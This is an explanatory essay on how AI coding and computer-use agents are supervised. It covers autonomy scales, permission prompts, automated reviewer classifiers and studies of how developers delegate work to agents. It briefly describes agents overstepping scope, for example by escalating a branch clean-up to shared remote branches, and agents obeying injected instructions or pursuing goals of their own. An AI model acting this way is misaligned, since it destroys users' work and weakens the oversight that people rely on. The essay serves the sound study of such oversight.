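# Removing humans from the loop as AI moves from tool to autonomous agent

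## What are the steps from an AI that suggests to an agent that acts unsupervised?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. A chatbot can suggest a command, but a person has to read it, copy it into a terminal and run it. Once a developer connects the same model to the terminal, it can run the command, read the result and choose the next command, so a person no longer has to be involved. Coding agents write and run software this way. Computer-use agents operate a browser or desktop by clicking and typing.

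Researchers define "agent" slightly differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts any software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes planning. It describes an agent as a system that makes plans to fit its context, in settings where the same step can have different results. Under both definitions, an action is something the agent does outside the model, such as fetching a page, clicking a button or deleting a file.

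A designer can put a checkpoint in front of any of these actions, where the action waits until a person approves it. In a coding agent, the checkpoint is usually a permission prompt, a message asking a person to allow one particular action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to require approval by default for every file write and terminal command. Many agents also offer auto-approve, a setting that lets actions run without a permission prompt. Claude Code's version is called "dangerously skip permissions", and some developers used it anyway, because an agent that stops at every command cannot work through a large task while its user is away. By August 2026 the default had changed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now sends each action to an automated classifier instead of asking the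 user.

### What a checkpoint is for

The example throughout will be the request "clean up the old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a programming project. Some exist only on one programmer's machine ("local" branches) and others on a server the whole team uses ("remote" branches). Once a team merges a branch into the main version, the branch is no longer needed and somebody eventually deletes it. Deleting an unmerged branch can destroy work. The request leaves open how old a branch must be, whether unmerged branches count, and whether the user meant to include the shared server. Anthropic adapted the example from a real incident in an internal log, which it classifies as "scope escalation". A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and the agent began by listing the remote ones.

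A permission prompt in front of the deletion can do four different jobs.

1. It can stop a bad action. The person sees that a branch holds unfinished work and refuses.
2. It can give consent. The branch belongs to someone, and that person may want to keep it for no good reason. An agent can be quite right that a branch is useless and still lack permission to remove it.
3. It can keep a person informed. Someone who approved the deletions knows which branches are gone, and can answer a colleague who comes looking for one.
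4. It can put someone on record as having decided. If the deletion was a mistake, there is a person who said yes and who can be made to explain it. Where harm occurs and no one can be required to explain it, answer for it or pay for it, there is an accountability gap.

The natural measure of the first job is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, human or machine, stops. Anthropic lists four sources of these actions. The agent may make an honest mistake, or it may be overeager and take unauthorised steps to finish the task. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads (prompt injection), and the agent may obey them. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The reviewer can respond the same way in all four cases, because blocking the action works whatever caused it. The other three jobs have no such simple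 measure, which may be part of why discussion of oversight tends to narrow to the first.

The jobs have separate histories. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the idea of preventing unintended harm comes from aviation, and that of authorising consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The paper also describes a history in machine learning, where developers use people's answers to train the next model. This benefits the developer and may improve later agents, but it does not protect anyone from the agent's current action, so it is not one of the four jobs.

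Because the jobs are separate, other mechanisms can do one of them without doing the rest. An activity log informs a person but doesn't stop anything. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits the files, networks and systems an agent can reach, stops some actions but doesn't provide consent. With a standing instruction ("delete anything merged before June"), a person consents in advance and on record, but to a rule rather than to any particular deletion.

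### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for the human's position come from weapons policy. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons into three groups. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The terms now apply to any automated process, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article about US military AI, defines them more loosely as direct human involvement in the process, human oversight of it, and human absence from it. DiNapoli grants that the terms are appealing and that they simplify.

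For software agents, the terms for human oversight are useful when they describe a single action. A person is in the loop if the action cannot run until they approve it, on the loop if they can watch the action and stop it, and out of the loop if they have no part in it while it happens. A developer using a coding agent may be in the loop for deletions, on the loop for edits that appear on the screen, and out of the loop for the hundred files the agent reads. Saying that the whole session has "a human in the loop" would be accurate for only a few of its actions.

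### Ten levels, and the point where silence changes its meaning

A finer scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Fully autonomous robots would have suited the work, but nobody then knew how to build them. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefits of autonomy without having to achieve all of it. The table below follows the condensed list in general use today. The last column, added here, shows what happens if the person does not respond.

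| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action runs |
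| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action runs |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The action runs |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The action runs |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The action runs |

The last column changes only once across the ten levels, between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes. The computer does the same work in both cases, and an attentive person has the same power over the outcome. The levels differ when the person is at lunch, asleep, reading another window or looking after five other agents. If the person doesn't respond, the agent at level 5 does nothing and the project is somewhat delayed, while the agent at level 6 goes ahead with whatever it proposed.

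This affects each of the four jobs differently. The checkpoint is less safe as a way to stop bad actions, because an action now goes ahead if nobody sees the message. Others infer the person's consent from a failure to object, which is reasonable if the person got the message and had time to think about it, and doubtful otherwise. The record shows that someone had an opportunity to decide, but no longer shows that anyone did. Keeping the person informed is the only job that level 6 still does about as well as level 5. Higher levels do it less well, because the person learns of the action only afterwards (level 7), on request (level 8) or at the computer's discretion (level 9).

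A veto is useful only if the human has enough time to use it. In the original 1978 wording, which Johnson and colleagues reprint, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the condensed version that most later writers copied, the human has only a "restricted time" to veto. An operator who gets ten minutes' notice before an underwater arm cuts a cable has time to stop it. A coding agent that shows a deletion command for two seconds before running it satisfies the condensed wording but not the original. Johnson and colleagues also note that the original diagram for level 6 contains no "stop" function, although the wording assumes there is one, and that a person is monitoring the machine at the time.

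Sheridan and Verplank titled their table of levels as a scale for "a single elemental decisive step". It took up three pages, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does. Researchers later applied the one-column summary to whole systems, and Sheridan said he was surprised by how seriously people took it. The restriction to a single step matters a great deal for agents because their sessions consist of hundreds of steps. An agent might list branches at level 8, delete local ones at level 7, and wait at level 5 before touching the server. Averaging these into one number would hide the level at which the irreversible step runs, which is what the user most needs to know.

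Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own level of automation. If an agent compiles the list of branches, works out which are stale, recommends deletions and waits, its automation is high in the first two stages, moderate in the third and low in the fourth. On the single scale, it is at level 5, with the human apparently in charge.

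The four stages help show why that appearance can mislead. The developer who approves the recommendation knows only what the agent collected. Suppose the agent judged each branch's age by the date of its last change, and left out of its summary that a colleague had opened a discussion of one branch that morning. The developer still makes the final decision, but the earlier stages have already determined most of what there is to decide. Johnson and colleagues use this point to object to the whole idea of ordered levels. They argue that if a machine filters the options, and the human has no other way of knowing what they were, offering options is not obviously a lower degree of power than choosing among them. They think the four stages only partly solve this problem, because the stages separate the functions without describing how human and machine depend on each other to perform them. A designer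 who takes the objection seriously would ask what the approver needs from the agent to approve well, such as the reasons for its choice and its confidence in that choice, before asking what level the system is at.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues built their scale for present-day agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is a research question about the economy, but the branch request shows the differences more clearly because a deletion can be hard to undo.

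As an operator (level 1), the developer does the planning. She opens the list of branches, decides that any branch merged before the summer can be deleted, and asks the agent which ones qualify. The agent may suggest a command to delete them, but it runs nothing until she invokes or approves it. She chooses the action, knows about it beforehand, and can prevent it by doing nothing. Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at this level, and recommend it for high-stakes expert work where leaving out a human could have legal consequences.

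A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work. The agent drafts a plan: list the branches, check which have been merged, sort by age, delete. The developer edits the plan, keeps the branches of her current project for herself, and leaves the rest to the agent. They work in parallel with a shared view of progress, each choosing some of the actions. The defining control at this level is her ability to take over the agent's part at any moment, but she has to be watching to use it. If she is busy with her own share when the agent deletes something, she learns of it as it happens or shortly afterward.

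At level 3, the developer acts as a consultant. The agent takes the initiative in both planning and execution, and asks her about her knowledge and preferences. It might ask whether the team counts a branch as old after three months or six, and whether to keep release branches. She can pause the agent and request changes by message, but may not be able to take over directly. The agent chooses its actions based on her answers. She learns of these actions when it consults her, so a good deal depends on which questions it asks. If it asks about age but never about the shared server, it makes the most consequential choice in the task without her input.

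At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a credential, or reaches a consequential action that requires her approval. For example, a developer might specify in advance that any deletion on the server needs approval. The agent then chooses fifty-two branches to delete. It deletes the forty local ones without asking, then stops and presents a list of the twelve remote ones for her to approve or reject. She can prevent the twelve remote deletions, but can only find the forty local ones in the log afterwards. Without her instruction, the agent would have to recognise that deleting from a shared server is consequential, which Feng and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of level 4. Their examples of this level include Devin, a coding agent from Cognition.

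An observer (level 5) can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent chooses every action, and when something blocks it, it keeps trying alternatives until one works. If the server refuses a deletion, a level 5 agent looks for another way to carry it out, where a level 4 agent would have come back to the user. The developer can halt the agent entirely but cannot tell it to skip one branch. She finds out what it did when she reads the log, perhaps the next morning, and stopping the agent then does not restore a deleted branch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where human intervention would make the result worse, or where a closed environment contains the consequences.

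The name "approver" is easy to misread, because the approver at level 4 sees only the exceptions. A person who must approve every action has the control that Feng and colleagues assign to the operator at level 1. Older versions of Claude Code fit neither role well, because the agent did the planning, as at level 3 or 4, while the user approved each command, as at level 1. Each role specifies both who plans the actions and who permits them, but a product can vary these separately. Permission matters more for what happens when the person leaves, and the 1978 distinction between levels 5 and 6 describes it more precisely.

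### A scale of what the system controls

The other recent five-level scale, which Mitchell and colleagues adapted from earlier work in a 2025 paper, ranks systems by how much of a program's course the model determines. It leaves out the user's role almost entirely. The right-hand column applies these levels to the branches.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still control | The branch request |
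|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | The model writes a summary of a list of branches |
| Router | Which of two or more fixed paths the program takes | How each function works | The model answers "stale" or "active", and fixed code deletes or keeps |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program performs | The model fills in the name of the branch to delete |
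| Multi-step agent | Which function to use, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist | The model lists, checks and deletes in a loop until it judges the job done |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by creating and executing new code | Nothing | The model writes its own clean-up program and runs it |

The two scales can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders. Suppose a coding agent writes a new clean-up script and then waits for the developer to read and approve it. Because it creates and executes new code, it belongs in the last row of this table, the highest level of the scale, yet its user has the approval power of an operator. Suppose also that a nightly job can call only one function, "delete a merged local branch", and never contacts anyone. It ranks one level lower, as a multi-step agent, although its user is at most an observer. A reader who used the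 table to find out which agent acts without supervision would get the wrong answer.

Mitchell and colleagues define the top category more narrowly in their text than in their table. In the text, full autonomy means writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", so a supervised or sandboxed agent might not qualify. They use the scale to argue that risk to people grows as people cede more control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

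Their ranking does account for how much a single approval can cover, which a count of approvals misses. Approving a call to delete one named branch permits only that deletion, while approving a two-hundred-line script permits every deletion the script might make, under conditions the reader has to work out in her head. A team could therefore keep an approval prompt before every action and still lose much of its control by moving from fixed tools to model-written code.

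### Autonomy, capability and access

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Developers can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. A plainer word for the practical side of agency is access, meaning the files, networks, accounts and credentials that an agent can reach.

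Capability, access and autonomy vary independently in the branch example. Capability determines whether the agent can tell a merged branch from an unmerged one. This is harder than it sounds, because some ways of merging rewrite the history, and a standard check then reports merged work as unmerged. Access determines whether the agent's credentials allow it to delete anything on the server, and autonomy determines whether it waits for approval. An observer-level agent with read-only access to the server can do nothing worse there than produce a wrong list, while an approver-level agent with an administrator's password can delete a colleague's month of work after one careless approval.

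Johnson and colleagues draw a related distinction in robotics between two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that does a room unaided is self-sufficient, while a Mars rover tightly controlled by engineers on Earth has little self-directedness. A machine in the middle of the 1978 scale can be fully self-sufficient and have no self-directedness, because it performs every part of the task but only at a human's direction. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A ten-line script can delete a branch with full autonomy, but keeping a repository in order may involve judgement about other people's work.

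Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it than when defining it. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement. If the agent falls below a chosen success threshold, it is run again with a user who can approve or reject, then with one who can advise, and so on with increasing involvement. The agent's level is the one with the least user involvement at which it succeeds. But an agent can fail the first round either because it lacks the skill or because it reached a permission prompt and correctly waited for an answer that never came. Both failures get the same score, although only the agent that waited has a checkpoint.

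Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool that can alter a database would have to renew it. An agent's level of autonomy is a poor guide to its risk unless one also knows which systems it can access. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the level alone is not enough, noting that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks.

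### The approver who never reads

One case is hard to place on any of these scales. A developer has a coding agent that asks permission before every command. After the first fifty prompts, she stops reading them and presses "yes" to each one. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) describe this as approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts.

Every scale rates her the same as a colleague who studies each command. On the 1978 scale she is at level 5. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the agent is designed to operate, so in their scheme she keeps an operator's control over each action however she behaves, though they list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question about approvers. The 2025 scale of Mitchell and colleagues does not include approvals, so the way she gives them makes no difference.

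A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on weapons counted some on-the-loop systems as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that they were "effectively out-of-the-loop". The developer would also be out of the loop under this test, which considers how much the human actually supervises rather than the role the human is assigned.

That verdict is nearly right. She stops no bad actions, is not informed, and consents to whatever comes. But her silence still means no, so the agent halts if she goes to lunch, which it would not do under auto-approve. She may also look up at the fifty-first prompt because the word "production" catches her eye. She still does the fourth job in full, because the log has her name beside every command, including the one that deleted the wrong branch. She could become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system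 that they barely controlled. A checkpoint like this protects the company that installed it more than it protects the people whose work is on the server.

### The agent that answers to another model

In the other hard case, a second AI model, called a reviewer model, checks every action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it in place of a human. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

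In such a system, a reviewer checks each action before it runs, but this step is not a checkpoint as defined above, because no action waits for a person. If we keep to the two parties in the 1978 scale, the human and the computer, then the agent and reviewer together count as the computer. An action that the reviewer allows runs without the person's approval, so it is at level 7 or higher, depending on what the person learns afterwards. Vorwerck does not claim otherwise, and describes human review of every command as both what keeps a person in the loop and the bottleneck that auto mode removes.

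The roles of Feng and colleagues give a less stable answer, because they define the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". The reviewer model in Claude Code issued no request, so it is not the user. Its approvals therefore don't count as user involvement, and the agent's autonomy has gone up. The result reverses if a managing agent hands the branch clean-up to a second agent and approves each of its commands. The manager is then the user, in the role of an operator, and the second agent sits at level 1, the lowest degree of autonomy on the scale, even though no human is directly involved. The definition suits engineers who want to describe how agents work together, but the level alone is little help in judging whether a person supervises the outcome. That also requires tracing the requests back to a human and finding out what that human can see and stop.

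A reviewer model can do some of the four jobs better than others. It can stop bad actions, though whether it does so more or less often than a tired developer has to be measured. It can keep a person informed only if someone reads its reports. It cannot consent to the loss of the developer's branch on her behalf, except in the sense that she accepted its judgement in advance by leaving the setting on. Likewise, the record will show that a model allowed the deletion and when, but it won't identify a person who decided on it, unless leaving a default on counts as deciding on everything that follows.

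## How do people delegate to coding and computer-use agents today?

People delegate to coding agents in five main ways. They approve each action, write standing permission rules, agree on a plan and let the agent carry it out, leave the agent running and review the result, or have agents supervise other agents. Many developers mix these, sometimes within one session. The five ways differ mainly in when the person decides and how much she knows then.

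The developer who wants the old branches cleaned up gets the most information by approving each action. She sees every deletion command before it runs and can refuse any of them, but she has to stay at the keyboard. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

With a standing permission rule, a user approves future actions in advance. In Claude Code, a user can click "don't ask again" or add a rule to a settings file, and from then on the agent runs every matching command without asking. The user decides once about a kind of action, without knowing which particular actions will fall under it. For example, a user who is tired of approving requests to list branches might allow every command that begins with "git branch". The agent could then also delete branches without asking, because the command for that begins with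 the same two words.

Under an agreed plan, the agent proposes what it will do, the person edits or approves the proposal, and the agent then carries it out with few further questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they take plans more seriously. Part of that gap probably has little to do with safety, since users often reject a plan to ask for a better design. Plans are hard to judge in advance because the agent hasn't yet seen most of the material. "Delete merged branches older than three months" is a sensible plan, but the person approves it before the agent has listed the branches it would delete.

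When an agent runs in the background, the person decides at the end whether to accept its work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The story comes from Anthropic's own account of satisfied customers, so it is evidence that some people work this way, but not of how many do. Pull requests suit overnight work because the new code does not affect the team's main version until someone merges it. However, the commands that the agent runs during the night take effect without this check.

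Developers also put agents in charge of other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) quote one developer whose "Advisor" agent checks the work of an "Implementer" agent and sends it back until the code is clean. Another built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The relay freezes and raises an alert if anything odd happens. The person decides what the agents check and when they stop, but may take no part in any particular exchange.

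### How long agents run, and how often anyone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures on how much freedom people grant agents. The company analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions. On its public API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, it saw agents from thousands of customers, but only one tool call at a time. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the interactions, and the researchers could not read the underlying data to check its classifications.

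They measured the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled and people returned from holidays, perhaps to more tightly defined work.

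The rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, so Anthropic infers that other factors contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It also infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own employees. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that one of its models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That comparison is weaker, as Anthropic partly concedes, because the five hours are the time a person would need, and the model succeeded only half the time, a low rate for work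 that nobody will check.

Turn length is also an awkward measure of autonomy because faster models shorten turns and harder tasks lengthen them. A 45-minute turn may be mostly test runs, while deleting a branch takes a second or two and would not show up in the figures.

In a sample of 998,481 API tool calls, about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or around 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks, at 67% of calls for the most complex and 87% for the simplest. Anthropic treats these shares as upper bounds because, in its checks, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a person may also review the work later, where the company can't see it.

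### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted Claude also rose over roughly the same range, from 5% for users with about 10 sessions to around 9% for experienced users.

The two trends are compatible. A beginner whose agent asks for approval before every command can redirect it at each prompt, so she has little reason to interrupt it in between. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is the only way to reject what the agent is doing while it works. Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy, from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and takes the higher interrupt rate as a sign of "active monitoring".

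That reading is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the February publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. The two rates are also averages across everyone at a given level of experience, so they don't show that the people who switched approval off are the people who interrupt.

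Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to go on alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Some of the corrections may have averted damage, but most of these interruptions were ordinary steering, so the interrupt rate does not measure the share of damaging actions that users catch.

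Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, while only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. An agent that asks which of two designs to build has brought its user back into the task, but it may still delete branches without telling them. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments.

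### Rules that allow almost anything

By June 2026, many users had delegated more than these averages suggest. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule for shell commands (text commands that control a computer), and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks already off.

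The rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code the agent gives it. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that could allow almost any action. A Python script can delete files or push code to a server just as a shell command can, and the rule would let it run without asking the user, who may believe she still approves the dangerous commands.

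### Who chose the autonomy?

Until August 2026, Claude Code required manual approval by default, so users had to take some step to run it without approval prompts. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode, which reviews each action automatically, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it began extending this default to most of the Claude apps. Users who had fixed a different setting kept it, and large business customers got more time before the switch.

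After the change, users who had never altered their settings were no longer asked about each action. Users with a broad rule allowing Python regained a check they had removed, because Anthropic suspends such rules while automatic review is on.

In February, Anthropic described autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. The model limits itself by asking questions, the user extends trust, and the product sets the defaults. This description is fair, but it leaves out how unequal the three are, since only the maker can change the arrangement for nearly everyone in a single day. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. By comparison, hundreds of sessions of experience roughly doubled the share of sessions on auto-approve. The two figures measure different things, but the default appears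 to be the stronger influence.

Anthropic can reply that it followed its users. A quarter of sessions already ran with no checks, and the company argues from its own tests that automatic review is safer than the way people answer prompts in practice. But half of command-line users had written no standing rule, and three quarters of sessions began with the checks on, so some of these users may have wanted to be asked. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and advertises that business users of automatic review produce about 25% more pull requests.

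Often the user doesn't choose even at the start. Garner Health, one of the customers in Anthropic's announcement, made automatic review the default for all 550 of its employees. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined designer hired by a coffee shop to build an ordering agent. The designer, not the customer, has to decide whether the agent should ask the customer often, report once at the end, or do something in between.

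Now that approval is no longer the default, a session without approval prompts is weaker evidence that the user trusts the agent, since the user may only have left the settings alone.

### What developers do besides approving

Developers who stop approving individual actions put their effort elsewhere. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four forms of oversight work:

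- *A priori control* happens before the task. The developer writes standing instructions, restricts the agent's tools, or keeps a list of things it must never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent and cutting the job into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

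The developers talked most about review and did very little monitoring. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When developers did notice trouble during a run, the clue was often indirect, such as the agent taking unusually long. This fits the 17% of interruptions that Anthropic attributed to slow, stuck or excessive work. The term "active monitoring" may therefore slightly overstate how closely people watch, since a person can interrupt an agent that has been silent for ten minutes without having read anything it did.

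The developers found review laborious. They understood the agent's code less well than their own, and after each correction they requested, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. They coped with four shortcuts: treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked wrong, and trusting the agent in areas they did not know well. One developer, who said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit", shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

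Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The shortcuts are often reasonable for judging code, especially if the tests are good, but much less useful for catching an action with side effects. Suppose the agent deletes a colleague's branch while building a feature. The deletion isn't in the plan, the tests still pass, and the summary of changes covers only the new code, so none of the developer's checks reveal it.

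The same people were also more careful when the stakes were higher. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system.

Park and colleagues studied the question a year later, when agents could run for much longer. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects, had them draw diagrams of how they supervised, and then applied the result to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. They started from Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. For coding agents, they arrived at seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. "Assets" are instruction files and other material that will guide the agent next time.

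The new scheme adds a waiting stage, which participants distinguished from monitoring because they were not watching the agent at all. One used the time to plan work for another agent, and another said he did other work or watched YouTube. Sheridan's supervisor intervenes while the machine is running, whereas a developer in the new scheme usually corrects the agent after reviewing finished work, either by prompting it again or by fixing the code herself. She can still halt a run that has gone badly wrong. Correcting the agent afterward works for finished code, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a branch.

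Park and colleagues found that developers used three strategies to keep the work manageable. They focused their effort on planning, specifying what the agent must not touch and what would count as done, and some then left agents to run for days. They delegated supervision, most often review, to other agents, and sometimes chose a reviewing agent that used a different company's model because it would have different blind spots. They also turned repeated corrections into reusable material, such as a file of past mistakes or a small program that runs a test after every edit. One developer preferred such programs to written instructions because an agent can read instructions and still not follow them.

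These Reddit threads are not a fair sample of developers. The researchers ranked threads by how much discussion of supervision they contained, and people who post at length about their agent setups are likely to have elaborate ones. In the first 30 threads they coded, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. Those counts reflect what people find worth discussing, which may not match how they spend their time.

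### Did professionals keep close control?

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) gives a different impression from Anthropic's figures, which came only a few months later. The researchers observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. They found that professionals mostly didn't "vibe code", which means trusting the AI's code without careful review. The observed developers gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent execute more than six at a time. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. No one in the survey thought agents were suitable for completely autonomous operation.

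The survey drew on people active in AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so it probably leaned towards enthusiasts, which makes their caution more striking. The observations are weaker evidence about habits. Each lasted 45 minutes, with researchers watching and asking questions, and few people would approve prompts without reading them under those conditions.

Much of the conflict arises because the sources looked at different kinds of control. Huang and colleagues looked mainly at control over the design and quality of the code, while Anthropic's auto-approve figures concern permission to run commands. A developer who auto-approves every command and then reads every resulting line of code keeps control of the software but gives up the chance to stop a command before it takes effect. Three of the 13 developers did something closer to the reverse on unfamiliar tasks.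 They watched the agent's decisions closely but did not necessarily read the code, and two of them rejected software packages that the agent tried to install.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The developers in the 2025 studies gave agents small jobs, which were easy to control closely, while by the summer of 2026 some people on Reddit were describing runs that lasted days. Even the enthusiasts in Vorwerck kept some decisions for themselves, such as those where a mistake would affect other people. The Nuro engineer who leaves agents running overnight checks each code review that Claude writes for a colleague before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set automatic review never to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

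### What computer-use agents still leave to a person

Companies that build computer-use agents make a similar distinction. A browser agent can spend money, sign contracts and write to strangers, and its user may have no technical training, so the main products reserve some actions for a person whatever the task. The table lists the rules in the companies' documentation from summer 2026.

| Action | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser |
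|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | The agent may not do it | The person takes over to finalise it | At launch, the task stopped |
| Logging in | The agent uses the person's existing logins | The person permits use of saved passwords | Impossible at launch; the person now signs in through a secure form |
| Creating an account | The agent may not do it | The person takes over | The person confirms any account commitment |
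| Sending a message | In automatic mode, a classifier decides | The person confirms | The person confirms if it is hard to undo or creates a commitment |
| Deleting permanently | The agent may not do it | The person confirms changes to their data | The person confirms if it is hard to undo |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: manual approval of each action, automatic approval, and skipping all approvals. Automatic approval is the default when the browser's side panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. In every mode, the agent needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website.

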